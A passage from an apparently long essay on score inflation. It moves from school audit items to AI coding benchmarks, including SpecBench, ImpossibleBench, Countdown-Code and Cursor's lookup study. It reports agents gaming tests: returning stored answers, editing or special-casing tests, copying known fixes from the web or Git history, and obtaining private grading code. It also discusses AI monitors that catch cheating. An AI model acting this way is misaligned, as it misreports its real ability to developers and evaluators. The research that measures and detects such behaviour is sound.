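In this invented example, inflation is 8 points greater in the fast-rising schools than in the typical schools. The total inflation in each group remains unknown. The typical schools might have none and the fast-rising schools 8 points, or the typical schools might have 5 and the fast-rising schools 13.

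In an early trial of the idea, the 1998 RAND study of Kentucky's KIRIS tests compared new questions with reused ones. Koretz and Béguin report that in three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were modestly harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with larger score gains. There was no such relationship in reading. The new questions had not been designed as audit items and resembled the old ones, so some of the coaching may have helped with both.

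### The New York pilots

New York was a good place to test whether audit items could detect score inflation, because state officials already accepted that its scores were inflated. Koretz and colleagues ran three studies with the state's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8.

The researchers first put audit items into a field test, which the state used to try out new questions. Each version of the test contained six audit items, but few pupils took each version, and they may not have tried hard because the results did not count. In the second study, they put audit items into the official test. This gave them large samples of motivated pupils, but each pupil could receive at most four audit items.

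The third study was unplanned. In response to concerns about score inflation, New York lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before. Koretz and colleagues treated these questions as audit items. Nearly every pupil in the state took them, and each pupil got more of them than in the other studies. However, the state's contractor had chosen the questions without the researchers' advice, and the questions could detect only neglect of previously untested standards, not coaching on the style of familiar questions.

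None of the studies had a baseline, so the researchers looked for larger gaps among pupils whose scores were more likely to be inflated. They were most interested in "bubble students", who had scored up to three points below the pass mark the year before. A school judged by its pass rate has a strong reason to concentrate on these pupils. Earlier research had found that they made unusual progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. The researchers also expected larger gaps among poor pupils and in schools with many of them, because teachers in such schools tend to spend more time on test drills.

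| Grade | Usable forms | Larger gap for pupils just below the pass mark? | Larger gap with poverty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes, in all seven | Yes for newly tested standards, mostly in the official test, no in the field test |
| 7 | 2 | Yes, in both | Yes for newly tested standards, unclear in the field test |
| 8 | 4 | Yes in one official form, no in the other, unclear in the field test | Small effects for individual pupils in the official test, inconsistent for schools |

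The fourth-grade results are the strongest. In six of the seven forms, random error alone would produce a link this strong with the pass mark less than one time in a thousand. The link with poverty was weaker. In the fourth-grade study of newly tested standards, being poor widened a pupil's gap only about a third as much as being just below the pass mark did.

In fourth grade, schools with more pupils just below the pass mark also tended to have larger average gaps, but this did not hold in the field test. In seventh grade, the pattern was very strong for newly tested standards.

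### Why many forms showed little

The researchers discarded nearly half of the forms because the gap was too unreliable to interpret. Subtraction cancels much of the pupils' real ability but keeps the measurement error from both scores. If the two scores have equal variances, classical test theory gives:

Reliability of the gap = [(r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂] / (1 − r₁₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r₁₂ is their correlation. Suppose the reliability is 0.9 for the ordinary questions and 0.4 for a handful of audit items, and the correlation is 0.55. The reliability of the gap is then 0.10/0.45, or 0.22, so more than three quarters of the variation in pupils' gaps is error.

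The gaps on the New York forms were less reliable than this. Koretz and colleagues kept any form whose gap had a reliability of at least 0.05, and only five of the eight fourth-grade forms reached 0.10. The shortage of audit items was a bigger problem than the shortage of pupils. Averaging over many pupils removes much of the random error, but a few audit items may still happen to miss the patterns that teachers drilled.

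Some audit items may also have been too familiar. The researchers changed little apart from the pattern they wanted to break, to avoid making the items harder for irrelevant reasons. On most seventh-grade test forms, pupils found the altered questions about as easy as the originals, which suggests that the changes had not removed the benefit of preparation. Audit items on mathematics outside New York's standards also gave weaker results in fourth grade, possibly because no school had much reason to teach that material, so heavily drilled pupils were at no particular disadvantage.

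Koretz and colleagues offer a more encouraging explanation for the missing eighth-grade result on newly tested standards. The rest of that year's test had also become harder, and they suspect that the state had made it less predictable. If so, the ordinary questions were no longer familiar enough for the audit items to stand out. The data cannot show whether this explanation is right.

The positive results, too, may have an explanation other than coaching. The researchers assumed that the difference in difficulty between ordinary questions and audit items was about the same for all kinds of pupils, arguing that their small changes gave no reason to expect otherwise. But even if that difference is constant on the scale of β, the gap in percentage points can vary with ability.

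For example, under the formula above with α = 1 and no guessing, a pupil with a proficiency of 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an ordinary question with a difficulty of −1 and a 50% chance on an audit item with a difficulty of 0, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap is only 7 points for a pupil with a proficiency of 2, who finds both questions easy, and 15 points for a pupil with a proficiency of −2.

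Pupils just below the pass mark are often nearer the middle of the range than the top, so they could have a larger gap than average without any coaching. A better test would compare them with pupils just above the pass mark, who have nearly the same ability. The pilots are therefore evidence that audit items can detect a pattern that inflation would produce, but weaker evidence that inflation produced it.

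### Objections and obstacles

Testing specialists began discussing the proposal soon after it appeared. *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a four-page comment by Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), covers topics including cheating and computerised adaptive testing.

A teacher who corrects pupils' answers after the test can correct the audit items too, leaving no gap between scores on the ordinary questions and scores on the audit items. But if teachers leak only the ordinary questions, the gap will grow just as it would with coaching. In an adaptive test, a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers, so pupils get different ordinary questions, and researchers must allow for each question's difficulty when they compare pupils' gaps.

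Koretz and Béguin also foresaw a political obstacle. Everyone in a school system that rewards rising scores benefits from larger gains, and audit items can only leave reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They concluded that states would need either a change in policy or an independent organisation with no stake in the results.

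## Visible and hidden tests for the same coding task

People often give a coding agent some tests along with a description of what the program should do. The agent can run these tests repeatedly, so it's no surprise if the finished program passes them. Hidden tests based on the same description can show whether the program also does the rest of the job. Audit items serve a similar purpose in school tests.

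### From the specification to the gap

The method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a *specification*, which describes everything the program must do, and two sets of tests that check only what the specification requires.
2. The agent receives the specification and the visible tests. It writes a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises the program, until it stops or runs out of time.
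3. The researcher freezes the program and runs the hidden tests on it.
4. The researcher subtracts the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed.

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

If a program passes 57 of 60 visible tests (95%) and 54 of 90 hidden tests (60%), the gap between the two pass rates, Δ, is 35 percentage points. SWE-bench doesn't report this gap because it gives a single result for each task.

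As with audit items, part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. How well Δ measures inflation depends on whether the hidden tests are harder for a program that nobody has fitted to the visible ones.

### Single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 30 large programming tasks. The smallest, a reader for the data format JSON, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. Tasks have 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones on average. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so every test can be passed.

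The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests mostly combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can select rows, join two tables and group the results. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The agent can read in the specification that people will use the features together.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs using three harnesses: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly called the agent and selected which version of the code to develop further, using one of three search methods. Linear keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch also works on one line of versions but retains the one with the best visible score. AIDE maintains a tree of versions and extends the most promising.

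The researchers' company, Weco AI, makes AIDE, and three of the four researchers also wrote the paper that introduced it. They therefore have an interest in how AIDE compares with other search methods, but the results do not consistently favour it. AIDE produced the highest hidden scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode.

Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower and varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

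### Longer programs and stronger models

The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger on tasks that need longer programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed. This percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the shortest task to the longest. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

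Length is a weak predictor for any one task, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, and the long tasks differ from the short ones in other ways. All tasks of 25,000 lines or more use the programming languages C or Go, while seven of the nine shortest use Python.

Long tasks also have far fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks in the short group average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, about one test per 100 lines. Tasks in the long group average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, about one per 840 lines. In the ten-skill example from schools, inflation grew as the test covered less of the domain. Inflation could likewise be greater on long tasks, even if agents worked the same way on long and short programs.

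Zhao and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the number of ways features can interact grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Tests of single features don't check whether these pairs work together, as they have to.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some. The measure of strength was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is only a rough guide to programming ability. The finding is also less informative than it seems, because when every visible score is close to 100%, the gap Δ is roughly 100 minus the hidden score. A smaller gap then mostly means that a model passed more hidden tests, which we would expect of models that are better at programming, whether or not weaker models had fitted their code to the visible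 tests.

### More search and more visible tests

An agent that starts with a clumsy program might turn it into a sound one with more time. To check this, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every search step. The typical gap never disappeared, and the gap among the worst runs often grew.

In an earlier study, included as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure, which the agents could check, was how fast each program ran alone. The hidden measure was how fast a whole AI model trained when it used the program. The success rate was 26.4 points higher on the visible measure than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

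More search can produce a worse result because the search keeps whichever version scores best on the visible tests. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE instead chose another version from the same run that only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

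In the earlier study, the researchers also had the model review its own work for such shortcuts whenever the visible score improved. On the graphics programs, this cut the share of cases with a visible gain but no real one from 78.5% to 59.1%. But on a second set of problems, about scheduling and packing, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Adding combinations of features to the visible tests had mixed effects on the gap between visible and hidden scores. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. A gap can also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score, so the hidden score is a better guide to whether the program has improved.

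### What a gap can mean

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". They argue that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests, so a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible ones. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can also fail the hidden tests even when the agent tried to meet the specification but wasn't good enough.

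Suppose an agent implements each feature correctly in isolation, and any two features work together 90% of the time. A hidden test that combines three features involves three pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the program passes such a test 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The program scores 100% on the visible tests, 27 points higher than on the hidden ones, even though the agent did nothing to exploit the tests.

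Four programs that Zhao and colleagues describe show how little the size of the gap says about its cause:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that returns stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database whose features do not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

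The stored answers are plainly reward hacking, since the program cannot compile anything new. The database is different because its agent wrote a separate piece of code for each kind of request, and each piece works. But the pieces do not share information, so grouping fails when the grouping column comes from a joined table. Someone who needed only simple queries could still use the program. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking here, and deliberate exploits were rare when they sorted programs by type of failure.

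A third set of tests, made up of new single-feature tests written to the same plan as the visible ones, could separate the two kinds of failure. It would be like the parallel form of Test B in the 1991 school experiment. The stored answers would fail these tests, and the database should pass nearly all of them. The drop from the visible tests to the new ones would measure how far the agent had fitted its code to the visible tests. Any further drop on the combinations would have another cause, most likely their difficulty.

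The supervised compiler in the table gives a rough idea of the gap without such fitting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it outside SpecBench, so nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests. Nearly all of its 14.5-point gap comes from hidden tests that require it to reject invalid code. The compiler's developers had relied on an established collection of test programs that are all valid, so nothing had prompted the model to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

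The 14.5-point baseline is probably too low. About half of the 299 hidden tests come from the same established collection, so the compiler had in effect been prepared for them. The median gap for agents using AIDE on the task was 55 points. Fitting may explain some of the difference, but the supervised compiler is also a much better program than most of the agents produced.

A gap of zero can be misleading too. Some agents on the compiler task had no gap because their programs did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

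### Telling a hack from an honest mistake

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which a gap does prove reward hacking. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they can always work out whether the answer is correct:

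Reward hacking = the visible check passes and the answer to the original puzzle is wrong

The visible and hidden checks apply the same rules to the same puzzle, so the hidden one is no harder. A wrong answer fails both unless the model has changed the puzzle or the visible check, which can let the answer pass the visible one.

Khalifa and colleagues used the environment to study how models learn to hack. When they trained eight small models by rewarding answers that passed the visible check, only two learned to exploit it. They then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before applying the same rewards. They had kept every example that passed the visible check, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. Several models that had not hacked before now learned to do so within 100 steps of the reward training, and one eventually hacked in 96% of its answers.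 When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples, that model hardly hacked at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Results on ordinary programming exercises are harder to interpret. For HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per exercise and hid the rest. They state that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same result. They therefore had another AI model read each solution that passed the visible tests and flag those that copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers.

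By this measure, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41% after training that used only number puzzles. The AI judge agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 41% is therefore an estimate, but a better one than counting every solution that failed a hidden test would give.

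### Crashes and overfitting

A program that crashes on a hidden test scores zero, just like one that runs and gives the wrong answer. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts these two kinds of failure separately. Its 25 tasks require a coding agent to build or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific papers. In ten tasks the coding agent starts from scratch, in ten it adds features to an existing product, and in five it tries to raise the score of a working agent.

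In the first two groups, the coding agent receives written requirements and two example cases. It can submit its work several times and gets a score and comments on how the work does on the examples. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six hidden cases, some of which involve requirements that the examples leave out. An AI model grades each result from 0 to 100 against a list of criteria.

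Eleven of the 50 attempts to build an agent from nothing finished with at least 90 points on the examples, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some drop was likely because luck will have helped some of the attempts with the highest visible scores. But the average hidden score for all 50 attempts was 11.2, so these eleven did no better than the rest on the hidden cases.

Many of the low scores come from agents that failed to produce a result. Wang and colleagues have detailed records for 270 runs on hidden cases. In 139 of them the agent stopped with an error, in 15 it ran out of time, and in 3 it failed another basic check. All 157 scored zero. The published scores imply that the other 113 runs averaged about 27 points, so these failures explain much of the shortfall but far from all.

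Overfitting can also cause a crash. A coding agent using the model Qwen3.6 had to build a tool that answers business questions from a database. Its program recognised phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for those examples. Its final score on the examples was 96. On the hidden cases, which involved other questions and databases, it stopped with an error all six times. The failure appears in the log as a crash, but it happened because the program could handle only the two examples. Other crashes had nothing to do with the examples, such as those of agents that tried to install software where the rules forbade it.

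Wang and colleagues repeated the ten tasks with a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, allowing two and a half times as long for each case. The average score was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. A third of the hidden runs still produced no valid result. Leaving those out raises the hidden average to about 47, still well below the score on the examples.

The comparison is fairer on the five tasks that start from a working agent, because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool and should be about equally hard. Across 25 attempts, the version the search selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Differences in difficulty are a poor explanation for that gap. In 14 of the attempts, Wang and colleagues found that the coding agent had tailored its work to the kinds of task it could see. Luck in choosing the best version also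 contributed, since in 19 attempts the winner led the runner-up by at most one visible case.

Examples can inflate the visible score and still help the agent build something better. On two tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples and compared scores on the same hidden cases. For the translation task, the hidden score rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, and stayed about the same with four. For a task on making presentation slides, it rose from 4.2 with no examples to 33.5 with two, but was only 15.2 with four. Each average comes from just three attempts, so the drop at four examples may be chance, but the gain from the first two is much clearer.

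Results for individual models are less reliable. In the main comparison, each model attempted each task only once. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the same tutoring feature three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the agents built from scratch, including its own, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average on those tasks.

### Tests that contradict the specification

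In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ruled out lack of skill as an explanation by making the tasks impossible. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and changed the visible tests to conflict with the written description. For instance, if the description implied that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. They instructed the agent to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test. A program that follows the description fails the changed tests, so the share of tasks passed measures how often the agent violates its instructions.

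For this to work, the altered tests had to be impossible. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered set of tests on the original code and on the reference solution, and discarded the task if either passed. This left 349 tasks in two versions, one with a single wrong expected result and the other with two tests that contradicted each other.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks in which one test expected a wrong result, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that handled the test inputs as special cases.

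A pass proves that the code violates the description, but does not show why. An agent may have decided that the test was right and the description out of date. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an old behaviour that the task was meant to replace, saying this would avoid breaking existing programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

The cheating rate on impossible tasks also does not measure how much an ordinary benchmark score is inflated. Most tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that cheats when it has no other way to pass may not cheat when it has one. Agents were more likely to cheat on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones.

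On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. On the SWE-bench equivalents, stricter wording reduced its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person worked better there, reducing GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

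AI developers have used similar tasks in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 included impossible tasks but, as Zhong and colleagues note, did not disclose how the company built or scored them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged hacking. Both rates were lower than those of earlier Claude models. They cannot be compared directly with the ImpossibleBench rates, which come from different tasks and instructions. They also do not measure the gap between visible and hidden scores, so subtracting them from a benchmark score would be meaningless.

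Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the ordinary scores, but agents could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

Because every pass on an impossible task is a known violation, Zhong and colleagues could also test how well AI models detect cheating by reading an agent's work. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is spread over many files. Claude Opus 4, the better detector of the two, accepted the explanation about not breaking existing programs.

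## Answers an agent can look up during the test

Most coding benchmarks consist of bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. Even if a model never saw a fix in training, it may be able to look it up during the test, like a pupil who takes a phone into an exam, and a copied fix passes hidden tests as easily as an original one.

### Where the answers are

The most obvious place to look up an answer is the web. An agent working on the Django username bug could open the project's public record of the fix, or download a current copy of Django and read the corrected line. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had used both methods on other SWE-bench Verified tasks.

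The answer may also be in the agent's own copy of the project. Programmers usually store code with Git, which keeps every saved version alongside the current files. Unless a benchmark's developers delete the versions that came after the buggy one, the fix stays in the project's history, where an agent can find it without an internet connection.

Using tasks newer than a model's training data does not solve this problem because, as CAISI points out, an agent can look up a solution published after the model's release.

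Sometimes an agent can tell from its test environment that an answer exists. In one task, an agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its computer, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

### Cursor's study

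The jq case comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 study by Cursor, a company that sells coding agents. The study describes two ways of measuring lookup. The first was an audit of 731 transcripts (step-by-step records of an agent's work) from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting ("Max") on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read each task and transcript and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor did not know which attempts had passed, so a pass could not affect its judgment.

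The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the transcripts and in the stored history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

Second, Cursor reran the benchmark in a restricted harness. It removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

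Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The table shows some of the results, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Ordinary harness (%) | Restricted harness (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
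| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the ordinary harness but by 6 in the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 went from roughly level with GPT-5.4 to almost 4 points behind.

A restricted harness could also lower scores by denying agents ordinary help, such as documentation. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this effect was small, since the same restrictions barely lowered its score. But a newer model might use documentation more, so the comparison does not rule the effect out.

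Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a reason to publicise flaws in their models' scores. It also recommends benchmarks built from private code, including its own CursorBench. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which is an awkward result for a company to publish.

The size of the drops depends partly on how Cursor ran the tests. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a fix by SWE-bench's maintainers, who now remove later history from the task environments. That fix closes only one of the two routes, the one that was much less common in the audit.

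### How much the lookups added

The 63% figure is easy to misread as the share of the score that was unearned. In points, the successes with a retrieved fix came to:

0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points

If Opus 4.8 Max could not have solved any of those tasks by itself, its score in the restricted harness should have been about 32%. It was 73.0%, a fall of only 14.1 points. As a share of the successes that used a retrieved fix, the fall was:

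14.1 / 54.9 = 26%

The model passed about 637 of 731 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of the tasks it passed. When it could not look up fixes, it passed about 103 fewer, so it could probably have solved around 300 of the 401 without retrieving anything. Many of its lookups saved work without changing the result, as when a pupil copies an answer they could have worked out.

This calculation assumes that the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes. If they also made other tasks harder, even fewer successes depended on retrieval. But more successes may have depended on it if the agent found fixes through package sites, which it could still reach. CAISI had caught o3 installing a newer version of a library to read the repaired code. Opus 4.8 may also have remembered some fixes from training once it could no longer look them up, so solving a task "without retrieving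 anything" does not always mean the agent reasoned out the fix itself.

The auditor may have made mistakes, and Jain gives no error rate for it. But if lookups accounted for only 14.1 points of the score, they would have produced just 16% of the successes, and the auditor would have been wrong about roughly three quarters of the successes it flagged.

The earlier formula for memorised tasks, c(s − s₀), works for lookups too. If c is replaced by r, the share of all tasks that a model passes with a retrieved fix, then s is 1, because all of those attempts succeeded, and s₀ is the proportion it could have solved alone:

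Inflation = r(1 − s₀)

For Opus 4.8 Max, r is about 0.55 and s₀ about 0.74. A weaker model that retrieved as many fixes, but could have solved only half of those tasks without them, would gain about 27 points, compared with 14 for Opus 4.8 Max. Equal access to the answers can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

Agents that search the web can also find leaked answers to many questions without their scores rising nearly as much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested such agents on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). On one benchmark, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, but the estimated inflation was at most about 4% on any of the six. The estimate is rough because it assumes that questions with and without leaked answers were equally hard.

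### What others found

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) independently tested the effect of stored history. They found that the software they used to prepare tasks removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. They ran eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, first with the later history present and then with it deleted. No model's score rose after the deletion. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

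Each model had only one run under each condition, so the individual falls are uncertain. But if the history made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of the eight scores would rise. The fall for Opus 4.7 was larger than any Cursor measured for it on the same benchmark, even though Cursor had blocked access to the web as well as the history. The harness and instructions evidently affect how often a model looks for answers, so no single correction will convert a model's ordinary score into an uninflated one.

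Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, looked for the same behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it chose 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge review the results. Copying from the stored history accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's. It occurred in about 1% of runs for Google's Gemini models and in none for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model had roughly 90 runs, so each Claude percentage is based on little more than a dozen cases. In a later talk, James Shi of Datacurve gave the same two percentages as the rate at which the models tried to recover a fix, which is different from the share of passes that came from copying.

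Datacurve's figure for Opus 4.6 seems to conflict with Cursor's. A model that copied the answer in a quarter of its successes should have lost more than one point when Cursor removed the history. Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve nearly all of those tasks without copying, or it may have looked for answers less often in Cursor's harness. Datacurve did not rerun the tasks with the history removed, so its audit does not show whether either explanation is correct.

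Lookup was much rarer in CAISI's older results. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 used newer code to solve two, and the four other models checked, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, solved none that way. Cursor tested a newer model on a different benchmark with different instructions, so the jump from two tasks to hundreds does not reliably measure how models have changed. But in Cursor's results, the newer Claude models' scores fell more than Opus 4.6's under identical restrictions.

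### Reading the transcripts

An audit can reveal lookups that a score conceals, but rare ones are hard to find. If a fraction p of transcripts contain a lookup and the reviewer notices a fraction q of these, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is:

(1 − pq)ⁿ

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a flaw to rule out that it affects 5% or more of transcripts. They assumed that human reviewers notice 80% of cases and AI reviewers 50%, so a human would need to read about 75 transcripts and an AI about 120. By the formula above, a human reviewer would need to read more than 900 to rule out a rate as low as o3's two in 498.

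Mohl and colleagues also built AI reviewers to detect four kinds of flaw, including access to the answer, and checked them against human judgements on 742 transcripts. The AI reviewers found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, some of which people would have struggled to find alone. They missed other flaws, and their accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. The human judges could see the AI's findings before making their own judgements, so the comparison may overstate how well the AI reviewers agree with people.

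CAISI had people confirm every successful case that its AI tool reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed, so CAISI's counts are best read as minimums.

### Closing the routes or removing the credit

Some evaluators now block access to the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no code history from after the original issue. The agent keeps the earlier history, which a programmer would have had at the time. Cursor's restricted harness removed the entire history, which is simpler but could remove useful information about why the code is written as it is.

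The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, found agents using both routes on SWE-Bench Pro. As *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, CAIS hid the history until scoring and blocked the addresses of GitHub, which hosts most of the projects. Blocking named sites leaves the rest of the web open, and one agent in Cursor's study found the hidden tests and solution on a page that mirrored the benchmark. CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

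Agents may also reach material outside the task environment. OpenAI says that in July 2026 some of its agents obtained private grading code from the company's research computers.

Other evaluators leave the internet open and penalise agents afterwards for looking up solutions. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, requires developers to submit a transcript of every passing attempt to its leaderboard. An AI judge reviews the transcripts, and any attempt that found its solution online scores zero. Interference by developers is a separate offence. Terminal-Bench removed one company's agent because the company had stored encrypted solutions inside it.

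Scoring lookups as zero measures something different from blocking them. If Cursor had scored lookups as zero in its ordinary harness, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%, although it reached 73% when it had to work without the answers. The lower figure reflects how often the model looks up answers as well as its skill, so it would be a poor estimate of how many bugs the model can fix. Rerunning the flagged tasks in a restricted harness would give a better estimate.

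A third response is to replace the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. It switched to DeepSWE, whose newly written tasks have no published fixes. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of that change came from preventing lookup.

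### When looking things up is part of the task

Programmers routinely consult the web, so a test that forbids it may poorly predict how an agent would perform at work. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes tasks that require knowledge from outside the project, and it introduces a search-equipped agent to study when searching helps. Blocking web access would prevent such a benchmark from measuring part of the skill it is meant to test.

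CAISI's *Background* to its findings bases the distinction on what the evaluator intended to measure. Whether the model knew it was breaking a rule does not matter for this purpose, because an innocent lookup distorts the score as much as a deliberate one. If the instructions never mention the web, a lookup may be weak evidence of dishonesty but still make the score misleading.

For Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells its AI judge to consider "what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent may install software and read documentation, but it fails if it retrieves the solution or the expected output, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out still gets credit.

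Under such a rule, an agent fixing Django's username check could read how `$` works in Python's documentation, but could not copy the project's fix. The right rule would be different for a company that runs an old version of Django and wants the bug gone. Finding the published fix and applying it correctly would be good work there, and a benchmark for that job should give credit for it.

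## When the hidden tests are wrong

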